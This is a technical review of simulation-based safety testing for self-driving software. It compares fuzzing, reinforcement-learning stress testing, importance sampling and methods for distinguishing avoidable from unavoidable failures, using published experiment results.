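*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues) tested version 3.5 of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a 2019 release of the LGSVL simulator. The program, AV-Fuzzer, controls the other vehicles on a motorway and a city road. Each vehicle can follow its lane, change lanes or aim for a new speed between 0 and 41 m/s. The score is a margin, the distance a vehicle could travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop under comfortable braking.

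AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm with two additions. When the algorithm finds a near miss, AV-Fuzzer pauses it and tries close variants of that scenario. When the scores stop improving, AV-Fuzzer generates 1,000 random candidates and restarts the algorithm from those that differ most from the scenarios already tried.

The researchers compared AV-Fuzzer with random manoeuvres and with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning. Each method had ten hours on each road, enough for about 167 runs at an average of 3.6 minutes each.

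| Method | Crashes on the motorway | Crashes on the city road | Distinct types |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Random manoeuvres | 0 | 1 | 1 |

AV-Fuzzer found its five types within these 20 hours. The other two methods found no more types than the table lists, even after 200 hours.

Random testing found one type of crash, a close cut-in. A car overtakes Apollo, moves in just ahead and slows down, and Apollo runs into the back of it. Adaptive stress testing also found a crash in which a slow car drifts into Apollo's lane and Apollo detects it too late to stop. Only AV-Fuzzer found a crash that depends on the timing of two other cars. Apollo plans a long curve around both cars and keeps to it after the first one speeds up. Apollo is still between two lanes when the second car accelerates and they collide.

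The comparison uses a single count for each method and road, so some of the difference could be luck, especially since random testing found only one crash.

### Many crashes, few faults

AV-Fuzzer ran for another 180 hours, and its total rose from 13 crashes to 59. All 46 new crashes were variants of the five types it had already found, so they gave the engineers no new type of failure to investigate.

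In the cut-in with two braking levels, for example, the vehicle fails at every starting gap from 14 metres up to 16 because its software brakes too gently there. A search that tries this range in steps of 10 centimetres reports 20 failures, but one change to the braking threshold would remove them all.

Guided searches produce multiple crashes of the same type by design. AV-Fuzzer, for example, looks for variants of near misses. Random sampling does not, so comparing raw crash counts overstates the guided search's advantage. AV-Fuzzer leads random testing by 13 to 1 in crashes but by 5 to 1 in crash types.

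A program can look for duplicates by comparing the paths of the other vehicles. Li and colleagues took one example of each type and measured how far apart the paths were. The closest two examples differed by 25 metres and the furthest two by 86 metres, while a car in the simulator is about 4.3 metres long. But distance is only a rough guide to whether two failures share a cause. The same late braking can cause crashes at very different speeds, and two nearly identical paths can trigger different faults if only one crosses a threshold in the software.

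The researchers therefore sorted the crashes themselves, using the paths and the likely weakness in Apollo's design. This is closer to what an engineer needs, but another team might group them differently. A firmer test of the groups is to repair the suspected fault and replay every failure, since failures with the same cause should disappear together. A fair comparison of methods also has to apply the same sorting rule to all of them, ideally without the sorter knowing which method found which crash.

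Li and colleagues take the lack of new types as a sign that the search was saturated, but it covered only two roads and a short list of manoeuvres. Adding a roundabout or a cyclist could still reveal a sixth type.

### Several requirements at once

In a more recent comparison, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Critical Scenario Generation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for scenarios in which a driving system violates more than one requirement at once. They tested Interfuser, a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data, in the CARLA simulator. In the first version of the study, the requirements were to avoid collisions and to finish the route in time. At each of six steps, the test program added a vehicle or pedestrian chosen from 36 options, which allows about 2.2 billion sequences.

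The researchers compared random choice with two reinforcement learning agents. The first agent's reward was an equally weighted sum of the two goals. The second agent kept the two rewards separate and trained with many different weightings. The table gives the number of collisions in 100 test runs on each of six roads.

| Road | Random | Weighted sum | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
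| 2 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent with the weighted sum caused no collisions in 600 runs, while random choices caused 19. But on road 4 it kept Interfuser from finishing the route in 99 of 100 runs. It had probably learned to delay the car for a steady reward rather than cause collisions, which were rarer. The agent with separate rewards caused significantly more collisions than random choices on roads 1, 2 and 4. On the other three roads, the differences could be due to chance.

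These counts leave out the 1,200 training runs. At its rate on road 4, the random method would produce about 65 collisions in 1,300 runs, compared with the trained agent's 34 in its 100 test runs. The agent must also have caused some collisions during training, but the study doesn't count them. So the table shows that the trained agent finds more collisions per test run, but not that it finds more for the same total computation. Training makes more sense if the tester will use the agent many times.

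For a later version of the study, Wu and colleagues dropped random search after it did worse in a pilot. They also changed the scenarios so that two other cars are present from the start, and the agent changes the behaviour of one of them at each of five steps. There are now five goals, based on distance, time to collision (TTC), route completion, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and the difference in speed from the surrounding traffic. The researchers trained agents on all ten pairs.

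This time the agent with a single combined reward caused collisions about as often as the one with separate rewards. Their average collision scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.438 and 0.452, and the difference was not statistically significant. The new agents could observe the other cars, whereas the old ones received only Interfuser's own position and motion. The reward for a collision was also 10 instead of 1 when distance or TTC was among the goals. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, so the earlier zeros are weak evidence against combined rewards in general.

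The two methods differed more clearly in variety. They produced similar numbers of distinct action sequences, but those from the combined reward resembled one another more. When the researchers compared the movements of all the vehicles, the agent with separate rewards had about an 81% chance of producing the more varied set. That variety should help it expose different faults, although the researchers did not sort the failures by cause.

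Which agent caused more collisions also depended on the pair of goals. Compared with the other agent, the agent with separate rewards had 13 times the odds of a collision when the goals were jerk and speed difference, but half the odds when they were time to collision (TTC) and jerk.

The counts of broken requirements can also mislead, because distance and TTC are averaged over a run's steps. A run breaks the distance requirement if the closest distance, averaged over its steps, is under 5 metres, so a car driving alongside in the next lane could be enough. A run breaks the TTC requirement only if its average TTC is below 1 second, so it can pass even if it ends in a crash. For example, if TTC is 5 seconds in each of the first four steps and the car crashes in the fifth, the average is 4 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that TTC violations were hard to produce because Interfuser controls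 TTC strictly, but the averaging may be part of the reason.

### The ARCH-COMP competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that analyse control systems, has a falsification category. Its comparisons are easier to trust because several teams work on the same problems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools on models that include an automatic transmission, a fuel controller, a pacemaker and a line of five cars. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement, and each trial ends at the first failure or after 1,500 simulations.

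The *falsification rate* is the number of trials, out of ten, that found a failure. A separate program checks the submitted inputs, because a tool's reported results can be wrong. FalCAuN, for example, samples the signals only at intervals, so some of the failures it reports are not confirmed when the checker includes the signals between samples.

The report also gives the mean and median number of simulations, but only for successful trials, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. One requirement is that neighbouring cars in the line stay more than 7.5 units apart for 50 seconds. ATheNA broke it in three trials, after an average of 46.7 simulations. Random sampling broke it in six, after 396.7. If r is the share of successful trials, S is the reported mean and each failed trial used all 1,500 simulations, the average cost of one success is

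S + 1500(1 − r)/r.

This gives 3,547 simulations for ATheNA and 1,397 for random sampling, so ATheNA needed more than twice as many simulations, although it had looked eight times faster.

The next table compares random sampling with three tools. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and rewards each step according to how much it contributed to a violation. ForeSee works on one part of a formula at a time, which avoids comparing margins in different units. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs. Each entry gives the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the mean number of simulations. All results are for inputs that can change only at fixed times.

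| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (30.7) | 8 (472.6) | 10 (1) |
| After a change into third gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10 (1.5) | 10 (13) | 10 (1.3) | 10 (1.7) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, the speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472.2) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (252.4) | 9 (316.7) |
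| The last two cars are at least 15 apart at some point in every 30 s | 10 (12.4) | 10 (4.2) | 0 | 10 (1.1) |
| The last two cars stay at least 8 apart for 5 s at some point in every 30 s | 0 | 8 (43.6) | 8 (522.8) | no result |

CRLFal has the best record on the transmission and the line of cars, the only two models it was tested on. It found a failure in 158 of 160 trials, although its developers limited it to 100 simulations per trial. Random sampling found a failure in 136 trials, using up to 1,500 simulations in each.

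GLLMPro found a violation of the speed limit on its first attempt in every trial, as did the language model tested by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. In both cases, the prompt included the names of the signals. ATheNA never found a violation, even though its developers had also built in a hint by making its score reward high throttle and little braking. GLLMPro did worse on a requirement that links the gap between the first two cars to the later gap between the last two. It found a violation in seven of ten trials, after 250.9 simulations on average, while random sampling found one in all ten, after an average of 37.4.

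In 2025, FReaK was the strongest entrant on many problems. It computes the input with the lowest robustness in a surrogate model. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that FReaK found a speed-limit violation in every trial, after an average of 4.5 simulations. It was also the only tool to find a failure in a steam condenser controlled by a neural network, and it did so in all ten trials when it could shape the inputs freely. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and none of that year's entrants found a failure in the condenser.

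Neither report names a winner. The teams ran their tools on their own machines, some tuned them for each problem, and many skipped some of the models. The limit of 1,500 simulations wasn't applied uniformly either. In 2025, one tool averaged 7,000 on a synthetic model, while Ψ-TaLiRo was limited to 1,500 for all of a model's requirements combined.

### From a transmission to traffic

The transmission model includes a throttle, a brake and four gears, but no other road users. The search controls the pedals directly, as Kou's search controlled the steering wheel, so success on this model is weak evidence that a tool could find failures by changing the surrounding traffic.

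The line of five cars is closer to real traffic. The search controls only the first car, and the other four respond according to fixed rules. But the model has no lane changes, pedestrians or sensors, and some of its requirements are about cars falling too far behind, which isn't dangerous in itself.

The experiments also differ in their number of simulations, and a method that looks adequate on a fast model can be too slow for a full driving simulator. At AV-Fuzzer's 3.6 minutes per run, a single trial of 1,500 simulations would take 90 hours. Random sampling found a violation of the engine-speed requirement in the table in every trial, after an average of 472 simulations. With the 167 runs that AV-Fuzzer had on each road, random sampling would succeed only about 30% of the time.

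The competition also stops each trial at the first failure, so it doesn't test whether a tool can find several distinct faults or how close its result is to the worst case.

### When guidance helps

Guidance helps most when failures are rare and the score gives some indication of where they are. For example, random sampling found no failure of the last requirement in the table in 15,000 simulations, which suggests that fewer than about one input in 5,000 breaks it. CRLFal usually found a failure within 100 simulations. Its reward after each step showed which part of the run had brought the cars closer to a violation, which provided more information than one margin per run.

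Random sampling is hard to beat when failures are common. It found a violation in every trial for 13 of the 16 requirements on the transmission and the line of cars. For the rule about third gear, it needed only one or two simulations.

Random sampling can also do as well when the margin is flat, as it is for the gear rules. For a rule about first gear, random sampling needed 20.5 simulations on average, compared with 40.7 for CRLFal and 36.4 for GLLMPro.

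A guided search can even do worse than random sampling. ForeSee never found a violation of the requirement that the last two cars be at least 15 apart at some point in every 30 seconds, while random sampling found one after about 12 simulations. The report doesn't explain why, but a search can fail this way when it gets stuck in a local minimum.

The way a tester describes the inputs partly determines how rare a failure is. Random sampling found a violation of the first-gear rule in all ten trials when the inputs changed in steps, but in only one when they could take other shapes. The transmission and the rule were the same in both cases. A fair comparison of two search methods therefore requires the same scenario space for both, because otherwise a difference in results may come from the description of the inputs.

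The published estimates of how rare failures are also need checking. For one of the fuel controller's requirements, random sampling never found a failure, which suggests that failures are rare. But another method, Part-X, estimated that 59% to 73% of permitted inputs violate that requirement. If so, random sampling would almost always find a failure within a few simulations. The checker confirmed none of the failures Part-X reported for this requirement, so Part-X's estimate is probably less reliable than the random sampling result.

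A tester can begin with random runs and switch to a guided search if they all pass. Ψ-TaLiRo does this, sampling 100 inputs before its Bayesian optimisation begins. On the same fuel-controller requirement it needed 101.8 simulations on average, so it typically found a failure as soon as the guided search started. As a driving system improves, random sampling takes longer to find the next failure, because developers have already repaired the faults that random runs expose and the remaining failures are rarer.

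## How likely are the scenarios it finds?

Suppose a search of a car's lane keeping finds two failures. In failure A, the car ends up 3 metres over the centre line, a margin of −3 metres. In failure B, it crosses the line by 20 centimetres, a margin of −0.2 metres. A worst-case search ranks A first. But if the conditions for A arise once in a billion kilometres and those for B once in 100,000 kilometres, a fleet that drives 100 million kilometres a year will meet A about once a decade and B about 1,000 times a year.

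The risk from a failure is its frequency multiplied by the average harm it does. B is 10,000 times as frequent, so A is the greater risk only if it does more than 10,000 times as much harm, which is possible. If one A in ten kills somebody, A causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and B causes as many if one B in 100,000 kills somebody. The developers could have good reason to repair either one first, but they can't tell which from the margins alone. They also need the probability p(x) of each scenario.

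### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) searches for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and apply it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. They point out that a search can almost always find some failure, so which failures are likely matters more than whether one exists.

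AST works on *disturbances*, the random elements of a simulation, such as another driver's acceleration or the error in a sensor reading. An ordinary simulation draws each disturbance from a probability model. In AST, a reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbance x at each step, based on the state s of the simulation. Its rewards are:

- log p(x | s) at each step, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives this disturbance in this state;
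- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure;
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if time runs out without one.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so a failing run's total reward is the bonus plus the logarithm of the run's probability. If the bonus is large enough, the program first learns to cause a failure and then to cause it by the most probable route.

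Suppose that in each half-second the driver ahead brakes hard with probability 0.001, brakes moderately with probability 0.01 and otherwise holds speed. Over ten steps, a run with hard braking in one particular step has a log-probability of −7.0, and a run with moderate braking in two particular steps has −9.3. If both end in a crash, AST ranks the first higher because it is about ten times as likely. This holds even if the second crash happens at a higher speed, because Lee and colleagues don't distinguish between degrees of failure. For the car that crosses the centre line, AST would return B.

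They solve the problem with a form of Monte Carlo tree search that needs very little access to the simulator. The program chooses only the seed of the simulator's random number generator, which then determines the disturbance. It can return to any earlier situation by replaying the same seeds from the start. At each point in the tree, it either tries a new seed or picks the known seed with the highest value of

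Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average total reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to this point and n is the number of times the program has tried the seed. The second term favours neglected seeds, and c sets how strongly. But neighbouring seeds have nothing in common, so the program can learn that a particular seed worked and not that harder braking works.

Deep reinforcement learning avoids this weakness because its neural network can generalize from one situation to similar ones. The network outputs an average disturbance, and the program samples the actual disturbance from around that average. Unlike this tree search, deep reinforcement learning needs access to the simulator's state.

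### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compares the two solvers in an experiment first presented in 2018. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at about 11 m/s and brakes for the closest pedestrian in the road. AST controls each pedestrian's acceleration and adds errors to the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. In the probability model, pedestrians on average keep walking as they were.

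The researchers replaced the log-probability with −ln(1 + M), where M is a disturbance's distance from the average, in standard deviations. A run without a collision gets a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the closest pedestrian at the end.

| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
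|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting near the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, starting 2 metres further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two, from opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Both solvers found collisions in all three scenarios, and deep learning found the more likely ones by this measure. Some of the gap comes from tiny sensor errors that the tree search failed to remove. Without them, the tree search's rewards would be −71, −15 and −104, still lower than deep learning's.

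The difference in speed is less clear. Koren and colleagues say that deep learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did, but by their own figures it needed 43% in the second scenario. They multiplied the tree search counts by 100 to represent the repeated searches a tester would need to be confident in the result. In the second scenario, a single tree search took 18,500 steps on average to find a collision, while deep learning took 800,000. In the other two scenarios, deep learning took fewer steps than even a single tree search.

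The substitute reward also changes which failure counts as most likely. Under a normal distribution, a disturbance of four standard deviations followed by three at the mean is about 400 times less likely than four disturbances of one standard deviation each. The substitute gives the first sequence −1.6 and the second −2.8, which reverses their order. A search that uses it can therefore rank one sudden jump above a more likely gradual drift.

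The second scenario was the most likely failure and the most useful to a developer. The pedestrian walked almost steadily, and the car hit them because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

### From one failure to all of them

The most likely failure may account for only a small part of the danger. If one kind of crash happens in one run in 100,000 and fifty other kinds each happen in one run in 200,000, the most likely kind makes up less than 4% of the crashes. The *failure distribution* covers all of them, each in proportion to its probability:

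f(τ) = p(τ) / P_fail if the run τ fails, and 0 otherwise,

where P_fail is the total probability of failure. A program that draws runs from f produces only failures, and produces common ones more often than rare ones.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, showed how to do this one step at a time. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. The program chooses each disturbance with probability

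p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s),

where s′ is the state that the disturbance leads to. Suppose the car ahead brakes with probability 0.01, and the chance of a crash is 0.5 if it brakes and 0.001 if it doesn't. Then v(s) is about 0.006, and the program makes the car brake in 83% of runs. Over a whole run, the v terms cancel except for the one at the start, which is P_fail, and the result is exactly f.

The method computes v by working backwards from the failures through a grid of possible states. Each car has 900 states, so the grid is manageable for two cars but too large for five. For five cars, the researchers solved the ego vehicle's encounter with each of the others separately and trained a neural network to combine the answers. They also let only one car deviate at each step, which rules out failures that need two deviations at once.

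The test was a left turn onto a main road. With two cars, 0.8% of ordinary runs ended in a collision, compared with 16.7% of runs from the new method. With five cars, the figures were 0.11% and 22.2%. Choosing disturbances with equal probability also raised the five-car collision rate, to 3.3%, but the behaviour involved was much less likely. Its average log-likelihood was −7.4, compared with −0.9 for the new method. In one failure the new method found, a car signals a turn but drives straight on, and the ego vehicle pulls out too early.

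A grid is impractical for long sequences of sensor errors. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples. The method, DiFS, first simulates disturbances drawn from the probability model. It trains the network on the runs with the lowest margins, uses it to generate disturbances aimed at still lower margins, and repeats. On a simulated lunar lander, 91% of AST's runs failed, but they came close to only 3% of the failures in a reference set from ordinary sampling. With DiFS, 67% of runs failed, and they came close to 88% of the failures in the reference set.

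*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to an intersection and checks it unusually thoroughly. The ego vehicle crosses while a second car arrives from one of four roads, and the program adds errors to the ego vehicle's measurements of that car. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks, until they had at least 1,000 failures for each road. The last column of the table shows the share of these failures that the diffusion model's samples came close to.

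| Second car arrives from | Ordinary runs | Ordinary failure rate | Diffusion failure rate | Gain in failures per run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707 million | 1 in 688,000 | 21.3% | 147,000 times | 80% |
| West | 50 million | 1 in 46,200 | 0.94% | 430 times | 43% |
| East | 11 million | 1 in 10,800 | 1.6% | 170 times | 78% |
| North | 2.5 million | 1 in 1,320 | 0.48% | 6 times | 90% |

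The gain was greatest where failures were rarest. It doesn't count training time, which was 16 to 90 hours per road on one graphics processor. Coverage matters as much as the gain, because the model missed more than half of the known failures in the western scenario. The researchers also set the sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of failures, so the failure rates aren't those of a real car.

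These experiments tested simple driving rules, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied AST and DiFS to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck as a car cut in ahead of it. The disturbance was an error in the car's perceived position. In 2,000 ordinary runs, the truck never collided. After training, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and DiFS in 3.1%. Training took another 1,000 runs for each method, and trying different AST settings took about 4,500 more.

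DiFS found much more likely failures than AST, even though AST is meant to find the most likely one. The average log-probability was −1,491 for DiFS and −2,870 for AST, although these totals also depend on how long a run lasts before the crash. AST's collisions were more severe, with a typical impact speed of 12.8 m/s, compared with 10.7 m/s for DiFS. A smaller penalty for safe runs made AST's failures more likely but less frequent. The "most likely failure" is therefore only the most likely one the program found, and the worst case it found may not be the true worst case either.

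### From failures to a failure probability

AST's 94.6% doesn't show how often the truck would crash in traffic, because AST trained to make it crash. *Importance sampling* is a way to correct for this kind of bias. Let I(x) be 1 if scenario x fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is the average of I over ordinary traffic:

P_fail = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx.

Suppose the tester draws scenarios from a different distribution q, which favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the integral unchanged:

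P_fail = ∫ I(x) [p(x) / q(x)] q(x) dx.

This is the average of I(x) p(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q, so N simulated scenarios give the estimate

(1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

A failure that is 5,000 times as common in the test as in traffic counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The distribution q has to give some probability to every possible failure, or the estimate will leave some out.

For example, suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is very close, and the tester makes half of the simulated cut-ins very close. Each very close cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, all of them very close cut-ins, the estimated failure probability is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 50,000. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million runs to be as precise.

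The estimate can also be badly wrong without any sign of it. Suppose one in 10,000 of the other cut-ins fails too, because of a fault that the tester doesn't know about. The true failure probability is then about 0.00012, six times the estimate. The test includes only about 500 of these cut-ins, so there is a 95% chance that none of them fails and the estimate stays at 0.00002, with the same small standard error. If one does fail, its weight is 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.002, which is 17 times too high. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but a single test almost always gives a value that is much too low or much too high.

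Long scenarios make this worse because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. Over ten steps, a ratio of 2 at each step gives a weight of 1,024, and a ratio of one half gives a weight of about 0.001. A few runs can then determine the whole estimate.

The best choice of q is the failure distribution f. Every failure would then have a weight of exactly P_fail, so a single run would give P_fail. But computing f requires P_fail, so testers have to approximate f. In the *cross-entropy method*, which the survey by Corso and colleagues describes, the program draws scenarios from a simple distribution, keeps the 1% to 20% with the lowest margins, refits the distribution to them using the weights, and repeats. At the intersection that Wang and colleagues studied, this method found no failures for cars from the south, where the failures were too varied for a simple distribution.

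*Multilevel splitting*, another method in the survey, divides a rare failure into more common stages. If one run in ten has a margin below 10 metres, one in ten of those goes below 5, and so on for six stages, the failure probability is one in a million. The program estimates each stage separately, starting from the runs that reached the previous one.

A good q can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), whose examples are a car's cruise control and a quadrotor drone, reports that the error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, while with ordinary sampling it was inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. Cutting the error to a tenth would then take about ten times as many runs instead of a hundred. But the surrogate model used to locate the drone's failures missed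 some of them.

Runs from an ordinary worst-case search don't have usable importance weights. A genetic algorithm or Bayesian optimiser picks each scenario based on earlier results rather than sampling it from a known distribution q, so the denominator of the weights is unknown. A tester who wants to estimate a probability has to plan for it before the search starts.

The frequency of a scenario also depends partly on the vehicle under test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that stays in other drivers' blind spots and so encounters more cut-ins. A test that begins with the cut-in would miss this. The paper proposes letting the vehicle drive through continuous simulated traffic fitted to recorded driving. The simulation makes dangerous events more frequent, then uses importance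 sampling to correct for this and recover the crash rate.

### When the traffic model is wrong

Every weight contains p(x), so errors in p(x) affect the estimate. If real drivers cut in very close three times as often as the model assumes, the true failure probability in the example is three times the estimate, and running more simulations won't correct the error. The model's probabilities are also most uncertain for rare behaviour, where many of the failures occur.

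Suppose two testers model how much drivers depart from their usual braking, one with a normal distribution and the other with a Laplace distribution that has the same standard deviation but thicker tails. The two models give similar probabilities that a driver will brake at least two standard deviations harder than usual, 2.3% for the normal and 3.0% for the Laplace. For at least five standard deviations, the normal gives one in 3.5 million and the Laplace one in 2,400. Recordings of ordinary driving can fit both models about equally well and contain too few extreme cases to choose between them.

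Errors that persist cause a similar problem, because AST in the form that Lee and colleagues describe assumes independent disturbances. If a sensor reading is too high by two standard deviations or more in 2.3% of time steps, five such errors in a row have a probability of about one in 160 million when the errors are independent. If low sun causes all five together, the probability could be close to 2.3%.

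Published models support this concern. Corso and colleagues had no driving data for their left-turn experiment, so they assigned a probability of 0.001 per step to a driver switching the indicator on or off. The likelihood of the failure with the misleading signal depends on that number. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, say that rule-based models reproduce overall traffic patterns but capture the full range of individual behaviour poorly. Models learned from recordings may do better, but the one tested at the Leeds intersections produced unrealistic crashes, although its near misses were realistic.

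One reply is to replace the measured probabilities with a specification. Warner and colleagues chose a noise model that represents the largest errors the truck's perception system is allowed to have, so a truck whose system meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulations suggest. This works if larger errors are always more dangerous and real errors are as independent as the simulated ones. The approach is much harder to apply to other drivers, who don't have to meet a specification.

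Another approach is to leave out probabilities. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the volume of the scenario space in which the vehicle is in danger, which requires no large-scale traffic data. But the paper shows that the crash rate is this volume weighted by the scenario probabilities. Leaving out the weights treats all scenarios as equally likely, so failures A and B would count the same if they filled equal volumes.

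Comparing two versions of the software depends less on the traffic model. Lee and colleagues extend AST to run both versions with the same seeds and search for the most likely failure that occurs only in the new one. If the model makes all hard braking ten times too rare, it understates the crashes from hard braking by the same factor for both versions. The error doesn't cancel if one version fails mainly when other cars brake hard and the second mainly when they cut in.

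The most practical reply is to vary the probabilities and see whether the conclusion changes. With importance sampling, the tester can do this without new simulations by reweighting the existing runs for a different p, provided that they cover the scenarios that the new p makes more likely. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) varied the inputs of an accident model and found that errors in perception and planning strongly affected the accident rate, while some other inputs hardly mattered. A tester can then collect data on the inputs that matter. Even a rough model may be enough to rank failures whose frequencies differ as much as those of A and B. It would have to underestimate A's frequency by a factor of 100 and overestimate B's by the same factor for the two to be equally frequent.

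## Could a good driver have avoided the failure?

An ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway when a car travelling at 10 m/s cuts in 15 metres ahead. Even if the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay, it needs a gap of 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to lose the 20 m/s difference in speed, so it hits the other car at a relative speed of 12.6 m/s. If the next lane is full, no software could have prevented the crash.

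An unrestricted search tends toward scenarios like this one. The margin falls as the gap shortens and the closing speed rises, so the worst case has the shortest gap and the slowest car that the tester permits. A vehicle that reacts at once and one that reacts two seconds late have the same worst case, and both crash in it. The result therefore reflects the ranges the tester chose and reveals very little about the software. Searching for likely failures doesn't solve the problem, because a likely failure can also be unavoidable.

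Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, use a slow cut-in to make the same point, that "do not crash" is easy to write as a constraint but trivial to falsify. A tester could narrow the parameter ranges by hand, but the right limits depend on each other. For example, a 15-metre gap is too short to avoid a crash at a closing speed of 20 m/s but comfortable at 5 m/s.

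What the tester wants is an *avoidable failure*, one that some stated reference driver or controller would have prevented in the same scenario. Write m(x, π) for the margin of scenario x when π is driving. The search then looks for the lowest m(x, ego) among scenarios in which

max m(x, π) ≥ 0, over all reference drivers π.

Suppose the constraint is that the cars don't touch, and the ego vehicle takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 20 m/s, it needs a gap of 53.3 metres. A reference driver who reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 35 metres. If the gap is between 35 and 53.3 metres, the failure is avoidable because the ego vehicle crashes and the reference driver doesn't. Below 35 metres, both crash.

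Crashes below 35 metres can still expose a fault, since a vehicle that brakes late hits harder than it had to. The tester has to check the impact speed to find this fault, because the crash alone doesn't reveal it. Establishing that a safe response exists is the difficult part, and researchers have approached this in several ways.

### Starting where a safe controller exists

Chou and colleagues begin by computing a *controlled invariant set*. This is a set S of traffic states with the following property: for every state x in S there is a control u such that, for every disturbance d,

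F(x, u, d) is in S,

where F gives the next state. If S contains only safe states, a controller that starts inside it can stay safe indefinitely, whatever the disturbance. When the car ahead holds its speed, the largest such set is easy to write down. It contains every state in which the gap is at least w²/(2b), where w is the closing speed and b is the hardest braking available. On the boundary of the set, only full braking works.

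Chou and colleagues therefore take starting conditions from the boundary of the safe set, where the controller has at least one safe action but few to choose from. They also solve the reverse game, in which the car ahead tries to force a violation. This gives a set of states from which the car ahead can always succeed, and a strategy for doing so. If the ego vehicle's controller makes a mistake that takes it from a safe state into one of these, the car ahead can use the strategy to force a violation. In states between the two sets, simple heuristics push the ego vehicle towards its limits.

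They tried this on several textbook controllers and on an open-source driving package from the start-up Comma AI. For cruise control, the vehicle had to keep a time headway of at least 1.7 seconds and a gap of at least 4 metres. The table shows how often Comma AI's software broke a constraint.

| Behaviour of the car ahead | Any violation, starting inside the set | Any violation, starting on the boundary | Gap under 4 m, starting on the boundary |
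|---|---|---|---|
| No chosen disturbance | 15% | 44% | 4% |
| Brakes at its limit | 29% | 48% | 43% |
| Strategy from the reverse game, with heuristics | 29% | 48% | 19% |
| Heads for 20 m/s | 43% | 56% | 1% |

The software did not crash the car in any of these tests, but it followed too closely. Every run began inside the set or on its boundary, so a better controller would have kept enough distance each time.

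The lane-keeping results depended heavily on how the researchers connected the software to their simulator. When they changed one of the vehicle equations in Comma AI's code, the software left its lane in at most 3.8% of runs from the boundary. With the original equation, it left its lane in 1.4% of boundary runs on a straight road and in every boundary run when the program chose the bends. Chou and colleagues warn that their simplified vehicle model may not reflect the software's performance in a real car.

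A comparison with S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, shows how much the restriction matters. S-TaLiRo found a cruise-control failure for Comma AI in 68 of 100 attempts, but only 51 of those failures began inside the invariant set. The other 17, a quarter of the total, were not proven avoidable. For the textbook controllers, the share was only 4% to 6%. Comma AI's software failed less often, so the doubtful cases made up a larger share of its failures. The same could happen to any vehicle as its developers fix the avoidable faults. When given starting conditions from the set's boundary, S-TaLiRo found failures in 58% of attempts, all of them avoidable.

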